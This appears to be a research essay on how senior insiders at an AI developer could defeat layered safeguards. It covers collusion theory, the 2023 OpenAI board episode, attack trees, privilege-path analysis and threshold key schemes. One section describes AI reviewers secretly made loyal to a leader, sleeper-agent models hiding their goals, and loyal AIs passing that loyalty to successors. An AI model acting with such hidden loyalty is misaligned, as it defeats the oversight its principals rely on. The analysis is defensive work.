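Employees sometimes do wrong to help their employer rather than themselves. In 2010, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell surveyed workers about "unethical pro-organizational behavior", such as misrepresenting the truth to make a company look good. Workers who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favors. The answers were self-reported, and a survey can't show that loyalty caused the behavior. But the result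 is consistent with what happened at WorldCom, where executives' gifts and loans helped keep key accounting staff compliant.

### Tirole's model of collusion

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published in revised form in 1986, gives a more formal account of how a supervisor can become useless. It describes an organization with three levels, in which a principal, such as a factory owner, employs an agent to do the work and a supervisor to report on it.

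In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the owner can observe every payment, an easy solution is to pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and to reduce the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults.

Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. If each reported fault costs the worker $10, hiding five faults saves $50, which the two can share, so the engineer will always report as few faults as possible. The owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to employ an engineer. Tirole acknowledged that this is an extreme case. If the owner could also observe something related to quality, such as customer complaints, the engineer might still be worth hiring.

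In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it. The owner can then prevent collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much to report a fault as the worker would pay to hide it, which is $10 per fault in the example. If the supervisor could also invent faults, the same payment would encourage false reports.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cited studies of French organizations by the sociologist Michel Crozier, in which foremen mostly sided with their workers and gave managers unreliable information.

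At an AI company, the board is the principal, the chief executive is the agent, and the five reviewers are the supervisors. Unlike Tirole's factory worker, the chief executive has authority over the supervisors' pay and careers. The chief executive can even promote a cooperative reviewer openly, since the promotion looks like ordinary management. If a reviewer could lose $2 million in equity by refusing to cooperate, the board would have to offer similar compensation or prevent the chief executive from taking the equity away.

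The model is less useful for reviewers who agree with the leader, because they need no reward to go along. Paying more for honest reports would not change the mind of someone who thinks the order is right.

Tirole also concluded that long working relationships help people collude. He suggested this as one reason organizations use outside consultants, move civil servants between posts and rely on impersonal rules. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could rotate its reviewers, but a new reviewer may not understand the system well enough to recognize a dangerous request.

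### Five reviewers

Suppose that all five reviewers must approve an order, and that each refuses a bad one half the time. If they decide independently, all five approve it in 0.5⁵ of cases, or about 3%.

Now suppose that organizations have different cultures. In half of them, each reviewer refuses a bad order 10% of the time, and in the other half, each refuses 90% of the time. An average reviewer still refuses half the time. But the chance that all five comply is:

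0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

All five reviewers now comply in about 30% of cases, nearly ten times as often as when they decided independently. Almost all of these cases occur in the compliant organizations, where all five approve more often than not. A regulator who surveyed reviewers across the industry would find the same 50% refusal rate whether or not their decisions were linked.

Adding reviewers helps much less than independence would suggest:

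| Number of reviewers | All comply, if independent | All comply, if culture varies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 6% |

Replacing one of the original five with an outsider who refuses half the time, regardless of the company's culture, would reduce the 30% to about 16%, which is slightly better than adding five more employees.

These figures hold only if one refusal ends the matter. A leader who can replace anyone who refuses will eventually find five people who agree. This would take fewer than six candidates on average in a compliant organization and about 50 in a resistant one, where so many dismissals would be hard to hide.

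In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, but the third-ranking official, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor.

### OpenAI in November 2023

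On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Helen Toner, then a director, later testified that the reason was "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and director, had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of consistently lying.

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, a power that an AI company's other safeguards may ultimately depend on. But by the end of the Monday after his dismissal, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among those who signed, although the Associated Press couldn't confirm that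 every signature was genuine. Altman returned five days after his removal, and directors Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

Loyalty to Altman is one explanation for why staff signed the letter supporting him. They said they would follow him to another company, and many publicly declared their unity. But Wccftech reports that some staff felt pressured to sign and that, according to one employee, nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. In a small company, employees take a risk by not signing a letter that supports a boss who may return.

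Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been planning to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that the lead investor was going ahead, assuming Altman would return. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, which made the threat to leave less risky for staff and more credible. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes an employee who didn't think Altman was the best chief executive but pointed to the "millions and millions of dollars" at stake. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff". Both quotations are anonymous and secondhand, so they show that some staff thought this way but not how many.

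The signers of the letter gave distrust of the board as their reason. They said they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care" (Vance, Ludlow and Savov, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*). They objected to how the board had removed Altman, and alleged the board had said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). An employee with no stake in the share sale and no great affection for Altman could reasonably have signed for this reason.

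The explanations are hard to separate even in one person's case. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Saving the company was therefore in his financial interest, whether or not this influenced him.

Why the staff revolted matters to anyone designing a board. If distrust was the main cause, a better explanation from the directors might have kept the staff's support. If money was the main cause, almost any board that dismissed a successful leader just before a share sale would face the same revolt. In either case, one event affected nearly everyone's decision at once, so the 747 signatures were not independent judgments.

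The revolt shows that a board's legal power to remove a leader may be of little use if the company can't operate without employees who want the leader back. It doesn't show that OpenAI's staff would have obeyed a harmful order from Altman, because they were opposing a decision by the board, and many may have believed they were protecting the company's mission.

### Reports of a boost for Musk's posts at Twitter

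The reported events at Twitter in February 2023 are closer to a case where staff might have refused an order. Elon Musk had bought the social network, now called X, the previous October. The newsletter Platformer reported that he was angry that President Joe Biden's post about the Super Bowl had drawn more views than his own. About 80 people reportedly worked on the problem, and engineers changed the software to boost Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received an abnormal boost.

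If the report is right, even a large team did not stop a change that served its leader personally. Fear may explain this better than loyalty. Platformer had reported days earlier that Musk had dismissed an engineer who suggested that public interest in him was declining. In November 2022 he had cut about half the staff and told the rest to commit to "extremely hardcore" work or leave, so the engineers who remained were not a random sample of Twitter's former workforce.

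As owner, Musk had the authority to order engineers to change the ranking formula, and the likely harm was small compared with the theft of a powerful model's weights. Some of the engineers who made the change might have refused a more harmful order.

### How much do staff resist?

Employees of AI companies do criticize their leaders, sometimes at considerable personal sacrifice. In the largest public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement is weaker evidence that employees criticize their leaders than its list of signers suggests.

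The letter's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter didn't ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its aim in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, so the signature is little evidence of whether that employee would defy him.

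The list does contain some signs of independent thinking. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, even with senior colleagues on the list, according to a copy of it by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have feared their employers, while others may just have wanted privacy.

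In an open letter urging limits on military AI, employees at Google and OpenAI accused government officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. That strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Such a letter deliberately links people's decisions so that nobody has to refuse alone.

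Resignations are stronger evidence of conviction because the employee gives up a job. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and called its safety culture broken. He said he should have stayed to fight for change but had found this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

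A resignation can warn the public, but it also removes someone who might have refused a later order. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees would refuse a certain order. If the company picks five reviewers at random, there is a 16% chance that none of them would refuse. If 20 of the 30 objectors resign and nobody replaces them, the chance rises to 50%. The leader is then more likely to get compliant reviewers, without having changed the company's procedures or dismissed anyone.

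OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 shows how unclear the limits of dissent can be. All three had posted about AI safety while working there. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so.

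OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face breach, even though talking to METR was his job. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company had been looking for the source of a suspected leak about the design of its Astra model. The three deny breaking any rules.

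A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's reasons for firing three safety researchers, and its remaining staff may not be able to either. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang warned that employees would now fear losing their jobs if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If they do, the firings could make them less likely to refuse an order, even if OpenAI acted properly. Legal protection for whistleblowers could reduce that fear.

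Wiblin argues that pressure from staff and the public has had a remarkable effect for modest effort, partly because AI companies worry about attracting and keeping skilled people. That seems plausible while those people are scarce. But staff have most influence over decisions they know about, and a leader can show a harmful request to only a few reviewers.

### What if AI systems replace the reviewers?

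Staff have some power over a company's leader because the company needs skilled people, and AI could remove that need. Forethought argues that even strikes and civil disobedience might stop working if AI systems loyal to one leader replaced the staff.

Suppose the fictional developer replaces its five reviewers with five copies of one AI model. If the model complies with bad orders half the time and its copies always agree, all five will comply in 50% of cases, compared with 3% if they decided independently. Small differences in the copies' instructions might produce some disagreement. But if someone trained the model to be loyal to the chief executive, all five will comply every time.

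AI reviewers could also be better than human ones. They have no equity or job to lose, and a company can test them on thousands of invented bad orders before relying on them. A developer could train them to refuse such orders even from its own leaders, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution. These advantages depend on who controls the training, because anyone who can retrain the model can change every reviewer at once.

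Testing may not reveal that AI reviewers have been made secretly loyal to a leader. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. It also describes how a chief executive could order loyal AI systems to build the same secret loyalty into their successors. Even an honest team that replaced the reviewers with a newer model might then reintroduce that loyalty.

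Buying the AI reviewers from several developers would make a shared loyalty less likely, since no single leader would control all their training. It wouldn't remove shared blind spots, which Yang found even among AI judges from different companies. It would also work only if the chief executive's staff couldn't retrain the reviewers or rewrite their instructions after buying them.

AI staff would also change the balance of power between a board and a chief executive. A board that dismissed its chief executive would no longer have to fear that 97% of the workforce would leave. But if the AI systems followed the chief executive's instructions instead of the board's, the dismissed executive could keep control of the company's work without the support of any human employee.

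## How can you find the smallest group able to defeat every layer?

If AI systems loyal to one leader could replace five reviewers, the number of names on an approval form doesn't reliably show how many people must agree to a harmful act. A better measure is the smallest sufficient group, the fewest people who can defeat every layer by acting together. If a company has twenty safeguards but one person can defeat them all, its protection depends entirely on that person's honesty.

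Few companies are likely to know how small this group can be, because the relevant facts are spread across departments. Security staff know who holds which permissions, while lawyers know who can appoint whom. To find the group, a defender has to list the ways all the layers could fail together, work out who could carry out each one, and trace how those people might gain powers they don't officially have.

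### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram with an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR branch. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND branch because the thief must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

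The defender then estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and works upward. An OR branch costs as much as its cheapest option, and an AND branch costs the sum of its parts. If listening in costs $30,000 and prompting the owner costs $50,000, eavesdropping, which requires both, costs $80,000. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to another branch, presumably threats.

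How hard a step is also depends on the attacker, so Schneier advised defenders to consider each attacker's skill, access and willingness to take risks. Erasing an AI developer's logs might be a thief's hardest step, but the log administrator's manager might only need to send an email.

To find the smallest sufficient group, the defender has to count people instead of dollars, and one person may be able to defeat several layers. Suppose only the identity administrator can change the access controls, while either the log administrator or the identity administrator can change the logs. Adding one person for each layer gives two, but the identity administrator can change both. The defender therefore has to carry lists of names up the tree. At each AND branch, the defender merges the lists and removes duplicates. At each OR branch, the defender should keep every alternative, because the best choice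 depends on who is already needed elsewhere.

People who draw trees by hand will miss some attacks. Schneier suggested giving the tree to someone else, who might add branches the first person hadn't thought of. Researchers have also automated the search. *How to Generate Security Cameras* (2015) starts with a model of an organization's locations, people, objects and access rules. Software then takes a rule, such as keeping a document confidential, and looks for every way a chosen person could break it. In one example, the routes to a document in a locker include the manager, who already has access to both.

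*Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (2020) describes a similar search. Each time the analyst finds a successful attack, they improve the policy and search again, until the software can prove that the insider has no route left. If the proof keeps failing, the analyst looks for a missing assumption. Such a proof is stronger evidence than one person's failure to think of an attack, but it covers only the people and rules in the model.

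### Minimal cut sets

Safety engineers use a similar diagram, a fault tree, which has a system failure at the top. A cut set is a combination of events that could together cause that failure. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

In 2014, Bishop, Conboy and colleagues applied this method to insiders who might falsify an election in Yolo County, California (*Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis*). To model the vote count, they interviewed officials, watched elections and read training materials. County officials scan each precinct's ballots and compare the result with the precinct's own records. If the two differ, officials rescan the ballots or count them by hand. They also audit a 1% sample by hand before reporting the totals to the state.

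The researchers' software found 12 minimal cut sets that could lead officials to report the wrong totals. One contained a single event, a recount that produced a wrong result. Another combined a rescan that produced wrong totals with an audit that failed to report the discrepancy. A third required a faulty original scan, a failed comparison with the precinct's records, and a failed audit.

Bishop and colleagues then matched each set of events to the people who could cause them. The modeled process didn't prevent one official from doing both the rescan and the audit, so one dishonest person might have been enough. Giving those jobs to different people would force that person to find an accomplice. An attack with more steps doesn't necessarily need more people, since election officials also performed all three steps in the model's longer set.

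The size of the smallest group also depends on how certain the attackers want to be of success. An official working alone could falsify a rescan and hope the audit missed it. If the audit chose 1% of precincts at random, it would miss a single falsified precinct 99% of the time. A defender should therefore ask how few people would have a good chance of succeeding, as well as how few could guarantee it.

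Bishop and colleagues accepted that a large enough conspiracy can defeat any process, and aimed to increase the number of conspirators needed. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri express the same aim as a formal policy that at least a certain number of users must cooperate to have all the permissions for a sensitive task. Companies often try to achieve this by forbidding anyone from holding two particular roles, but that rule may require fewer people than intended. If a task needs permissions A, B and C, forbidding anyone to hold both A and B ensures that the task requires at least two people, but not three, because one of them may also hold C.

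### Chains of privileges

A cut set identifies the steps that must go wrong, but one person may be able to gain the power to carry out someone else's step. Privilege-path analysis looks for ways this could happen. It represents accounts, groups and machines as points, and draws an arrow from one point to another when existing rights let whoever controls the first also control the second. Software then searches for chains of arrows. For example, a help-desk account might control a manager's account, which controls membership of the log team, which controls the logs. The help desk could then control the logs, even if the company never intended to allow it.

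Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, used about a week of data from March 2007 to map one large organization as roughly 352,000 points and 4.5 million arrows. For 981 of the 1,000 machines they sampled, an intruder who controlled that machine could follow chains of rights to more than 1,000 others. They blamed locally reasonable decisions to grant access that had accumulated, and said large organizations had no tools to understand the combined effect.

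Their software proposed arrows to remove, and the researchers decided which proposals to accept, following guidelines based on work with the organization's administrators. The software learned from these decisions. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines still led to more than 1,000 others. The best combination of simple rules they tried, which ranked each group or account separately, left more than 240. Looking at the whole map therefore helped a great deal, at least in this organization.

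Those data are almost two decades old, but Ngo's *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes much the same problem in Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used system for managing accounts and permissions. It cites a 2025 report that found about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to the most powerful accounts and systems. This figure is secondhand, and the surveyed networks may not be typical.

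A defender who finds thousands of dangerous paths must still choose which arrows to remove. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives the example of an administrator who needs an hour to review and block each arrow, and so can block eight in a working day. Choosing the best eight is hard for a computer in general, although *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) argues that this doesn't rule out methods that work on real networks. Some arrows must also stay because people need those rights to do their jobs. Ngo's proposed software therefore shows an administrator one dangerous path at a time and lets them choose which of its arrows to remove.

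These searches usually measure how far one intruder could get. Researchers working on the take-grant model, an older theory of how users pass rights to one another, have also asked how many people must take part. They call this "conspiracy", which UC Davis' *Lecture 3, April 3* (2026) defines as the minimum number of actors needed to pass on a right. In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) calculated how many actors are necessary and sufficient to share information, and used the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

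An ordinary path search treats every arrow as sufficient by itself, which is wrong for a rule that requires two keys. The defender has to use path analysis to find everything a group can reach, then check whether this includes every event in some cut set. The search has to treat each group as a whole, because two people together may gain a right that neither could gain alone. In a company with 1,000 employees, a computer can check all of the about 167 million possible groups of up to three people. There are more than a quadrillion groups of six, so for larger groups the defender would have to leave out employees who have no relevant rights.

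### The rights that technical maps omit

A map of accounts and permissions would show no arrow from the fictional developer's chief executive to the log administrator, because the chief executive has no privileged account. To include senior insiders, the defender has to add arrows for authority:

| Right | What it can do to a safeguard | Where to find out who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Put a cooperative person in charge | Company bylaws and hiring rules |
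| Dismiss | Remove someone who refuses | Employment contracts and bylaws |
| Instruct | Get the administrator to make a change | Reporting lines |
| Rewrite a policy | Permit an act that the old policy forbade | The approval rules for each policy |
| Cut a budget | Leave it without enough staff or equipment | Spending rules |

*Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insiders, separates people who break a security policy using legitimate access from those who obtain unauthorized access. Technical maps are most useful for finding people in the second group and may miss changes a chief executive is authorized to make.

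Authority is less reliable than a technical permission. A computer carries out an administrator's command, but an employee may refuse an order, ask for it in writing or tell someone else. Replacing that employee might take weeks, and cutting a budget might take until the next financial year. The defender should record these conditions and delays on the map and calculate the smallest group twice, once assuming staff obey and once assuming they don't.

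The map also has to continue above the chief executive. If three of a company's five directors can appoint a new chief executive, those three can gain the powers of the job. One shareholder with enough votes to replace the board may be able to do the same. The defender can stop mapping only at a person or institution that nobody on the map can appoint, dismiss or instruct.

### From six people to one

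At the fictional developer, call the training lead T, the identity administrator I, the log administrator L, the auditor A, and the three keyholders K₁, K₂ and K₃, any two of whom can release the weights. According to their job descriptions, defeating every layer requires:

T and I and L and A and (K₁ and K₂, or K₁ and K₃, or K₂ and K₃)

This gives three minimal groups, one for each pair of keyholders, and each group has six people.

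Technical rights reduce the number of people needed. The identity administrator can take over the log administrator's role and hide the act from the logs. Even an honest auditor would then find nothing, because the auditor reads only those logs. The smallest sufficient group therefore has four people, made up of the training lead, the identity administrator and two keyholders. Insiders who didn't mind getting caught afterwards could ignore the logs and the audit, so the same four would also be enough for them on paper.

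The count of four depends on the company not already having an unrestricted model. If it kept one behind the main identity system, the identity administrator could grant access to it, and three people would be enough without the training lead. The count also depends on the keys holding the secret that decrypts the weights, not just confirming a login.

Counting the chief executive's authority over employees reduces the smallest group to one. The chief executive can appoint or instruct all seven employees, so if they comply, the chief executive needs no willing conspirator. At least four of them would still have to act, and each could refuse. If one keyholder refused, the chief executive could use the other two, but two refusals would block the release until the chief executive replaced one of those keyholders. Whether the employees would refuse is uncertain, because loyalty or money may influence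 them all in the same way.

Suppose, however, that the company can't release the weights without a key held by an outsider whom it cannot replace. The chief executive then needs a second, independent person:

| What the map includes | Smallest sufficient group | People |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | Training lead, identity administrator, log administrator, auditor, two keyholders | 6 |
| Technical rights | Training lead, identity administrator, two keyholders | 4 |
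| Authority, if staff comply | Chief executive | 1 |
| A required outside key | Chief executive and outside keyholder | 2 |

The release must require the outsider's key. If the company made the outsider a fourth keyholder but still let any two keys release the weights, the chief executive could use two internal keys, and the smallest group would still be one person. The same would be true if the chief executive could abolish the requirement or had access to another copy of the weights.

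The original design required six people only on paper, because the chief executive could replace any of the internal staff who refused. Requiring two people is safer, despite the smaller number, because the chief executive could not proceed if the outsider refused.

### How wrong can the map be?

Maps quickly go out of date. According to Ngo, permissions drift away from good practice as administrators make mistakes, employees take on overlapping roles, and old rights remain in place. Repairs based on a single snapshot therefore become less effective over time. Dunagan and colleagues checked administrative rights on each machine only periodically, so even a new map could miss recent changes. A company should recalculate the smallest group on a regular schedule, and also after any reorganization or change to an important policy.

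Informal influence, like Jérôme Kerviel's over Société Générale's control staff, is harder to record. Interviewers can uncover some of it, for example by asking administrators whose urgent requests they would carry out before checking them. But employees may not want to name a powerful colleague, and may not realize how readily they would comply.

Errors of this kind can make the calculated number too high if a path was missed, or too low if an arrow doesn't work in practice, such as an order that staff would refuse. The number also doesn't measure how likely a group is to act together. Two old friends may conspire more readily than two strangers, and two people with the same boss may receive the same order.

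A leaked map would help an attacker. Dunagan and colleagues analyzed only one organization in detail because their data amounted to "a map for how to compromise these machines". They also withheld the exact number of reachable machines when it exceeded 1,000. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* warns that BloodHound, a popular mapping tool, makes Active Directory easier to attack. Defenders use such tools too, and the attack paths would still exist if no one mapped them.

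A company can reduce the danger by keeping the complete map outside its main identity system and giving each team only the part it needs to fix. The board may need to know that one person can defeat every layer, but it doesn't need the technical details of each path. The chief executive shouldn't be able to control or edit the analysis, because a dishonest one could use it as a guide or remove unwelcome findings.

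### Checking the map with an exercise

Measures based on network maps are quick to calculate, but Morning, Tauritz and Kent think they are often of little use for predicting what will happen in the real world. They consider simulations and real-world exercises more realistic, but potentially expensive and slow. A sensible compromise is to use the map to find the smallest groups, then test a few of the most important paths with simulations or exercises.

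An exercise needs written permission from someone with authority over everyone it tests. The security chief can authorize a test of the identity administrator, but the board or its audit committee should approve a test of the chief executive's powers. The permission should name the systems and people involved, set a time limit, and identify someone who can stop the exercise at any time. Testers should use a worthless file in place of the model's weights and a copy of the log system in place of the real one, so a successful test does no harm.

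At the fictional developer, testers could check whether the identity administrator's account can take over the copied log system and whether the auditor notices. They could also try to release the worthless file with only the internal keys. If the file opens, the system does not enforce the policy's requirement for an outside key.

Testing authority is more delicate because it involves deceiving employees. With the board's consent, the chief executive could order the log administrator to shorten log retention on the copied system without the usual second approval, and see whether the administrator complies, refuses or reports the order. The company should promise in advance not to punish anyone for what they do in such exercises, and should explain the test soon afterwards. Otherwise, staff may learn to treat real misconduct as another test. Asking employees to discuss a hypothetical order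 would avoid the deception, but they may claim to be braver than they are.

A successful test proves that a path works, but a failed test is only weak evidence that it doesn't. If each employee had a 30% chance of carrying out a bad order, independently of the others, a test of three employees would find that all of them refuse about a third of the time. Staff may also behave better if they suspect a test, and a harmless test order can't reproduce the pressure of a real one from a leader who could end their careers.

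## Do hardware keys and multi-party approval hold against a senior insider?

The fictional developer's chief executive could defeat every internal layer alone, and only requiring a key held outside the company raised the minimum number of people needed to two. Hardware keys appeal to defenders because a machine enforces them. A chief executive can order an employee to hand over a card, but can't order a device to accept two cards when it needs three. How much this limits a leader depends on who chose the cardholders, who configured the device, and what the cardholders believe they are approving.

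### Sharing control of a key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores a cryptographic key and uses it to sign or decrypt files on request, without revealing the key. A dishonest employee who gets access for an afternoon can misuse the key during that time but can't copy it to use later. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) adds that some modules can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

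If one person could operate the module alone, that person would still control the key. Threshold schemes therefore require any m of n holders to act together. Under a three-of-seven rule, three dishonest holders can misuse the key, and five must refuse in order to block its use. Under a five-of-seven rule, misuse takes five holders and blocking takes three. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of being willing to help a thief, the chance that at least three would be willing is about 2.6%, and the chance that at least five would be is about 0.02%. The higher threshold is much safer against theft, but losing three cards would make the key unusable.

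One way to build a threshold scheme is to split the secret itself. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it:

1. The person splitting the secret picks a random number, say 4, and writes the line y = 7 + 4x.
2. Each holder gets one point on the line. The points are (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19).
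3. If the first and third holders meet, they can calculate the slope, (19 − 11) / (3 − 1) = 4. The line therefore crosses x = 0 at 11 − 4 = 7, which is the secret.

A single holder has only one point, and lines through that point can cross x = 0 anywhere. To require three holders, the splitter uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds require more complicated curves. Real systems use huge numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share doesn't rule out any possible secret.

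Once the holders combine their shares, the whole secret exists on one computer, and whoever runs it could copy the secret. Designers can avoid this by combining the shares inside a hardware security module (HSM), or by using a multisignature scheme, in which each holder has a separate key and the system counts signatures.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain with a single root key at the top. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates this key under a contract from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. A company, Verisign, maintains the list of names that the key protects.

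PTI keeps the DNS root zone's key-signing key in hardware security modules at two secure sites. Each site has its own seven "Crypto Officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a module. Another seven people hold shares of the secret that protects the backups, and five of them must cooperate to rebuild it.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists these 21 people under 17 countries. They volunteer by submitting statements of interest, and nobody directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign can serve. Each officer has a physical key to a safe deposit box at the site. The box holds a card used to activate the root key, and officers carry neither the card nor the root key. The policy publishes the PIN that all the cards share, so the cards' protection comes from the boxes and the building.

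The officers usually meet four times a year for a signing ceremony. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the keys that need signatures for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN and Verisign staff attend, along with outside auditors and sometimes guests. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs, photographs, and independent audit reports in *DNSSEC Information*, so people who weren't there can review them.

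This is about as public as the use of a secret key can be, but PTI can proceed without the officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes if the officers can't attend and there is no time to reschedule. Staff must film the drilling and produce signed statements about it.

A milder version of this occurred in April 2020, during the pandemic. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four representatives sent their deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that different staff members looked after the keys, that only seven people would be in the facility, and that the representatives would take part remotely. ICANN's board approved the plan, and anyone could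 watch online. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that no other ceremony would be needed that year. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but for one ceremony the operator's side physically controlled everything needed to use the key.

The officers also have no vote on the policy. The operator's Policy Management Authority, a committee, approves any change to it, and a PTI security function maintains the list of officers. The ceremonies therefore seem better at stopping secret misuse by a few employees than at stopping the operator's leaders from openly taking control. This fits IANA's stated purpose for involving outsiders, which is to improve confidence in the system.

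### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough to recognize a mistake or an unauthorized act by the other. In a Minuteman missile control center, two officers check that a launch order is authentic and then turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

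The two-person rule prevents a lone officer from launching a missile, but it isn't meant to restrain the president, who needs nobody's consent to order a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. There was some logic to its position, because deterrence depends on crews who carry out valid orders promptly, and a crew that judged each order for itself might fail to respond to an attack.

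The Air Force trains both officers to make the same decision when they get the same order. Root key officers have different employers and can stay home if they object. The NSA's two-person rule for administrators is closer to the Air Force model, since both administrators answer to the same director.

### Ronin's nine keys

Ronin is a blockchain network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. Players used a "bridge" to move cryptocurrency between Ronin and the Ethereum network. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and Fortune (2022) reports that every deposit or withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

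The company behind the game, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021 it asked the Axie DAO, a community organization for the game, for help with heavy traffic. The DAO ran a fifth validator and gave Sky Mavis permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's own account.

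On 23 March 2022, attackers who had deceived one Sky Mavis employee got into the company's systems. They took control of its four keys, used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature, and withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) values the loss at $624 million. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only on 29 March, because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

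Access to Sky Mavis's systems was enough to obtain all five required signatures, although the scheme appeared to require five separate decisions. If a scheme requires m signatures and one party controls k of the keys, that party needs only m − k more, which in this case was 5 − 5 = 0. The attackers were outsiders, but a senior insider with authority over the same systems could have obtained the same five signatures without deceiving anyone.

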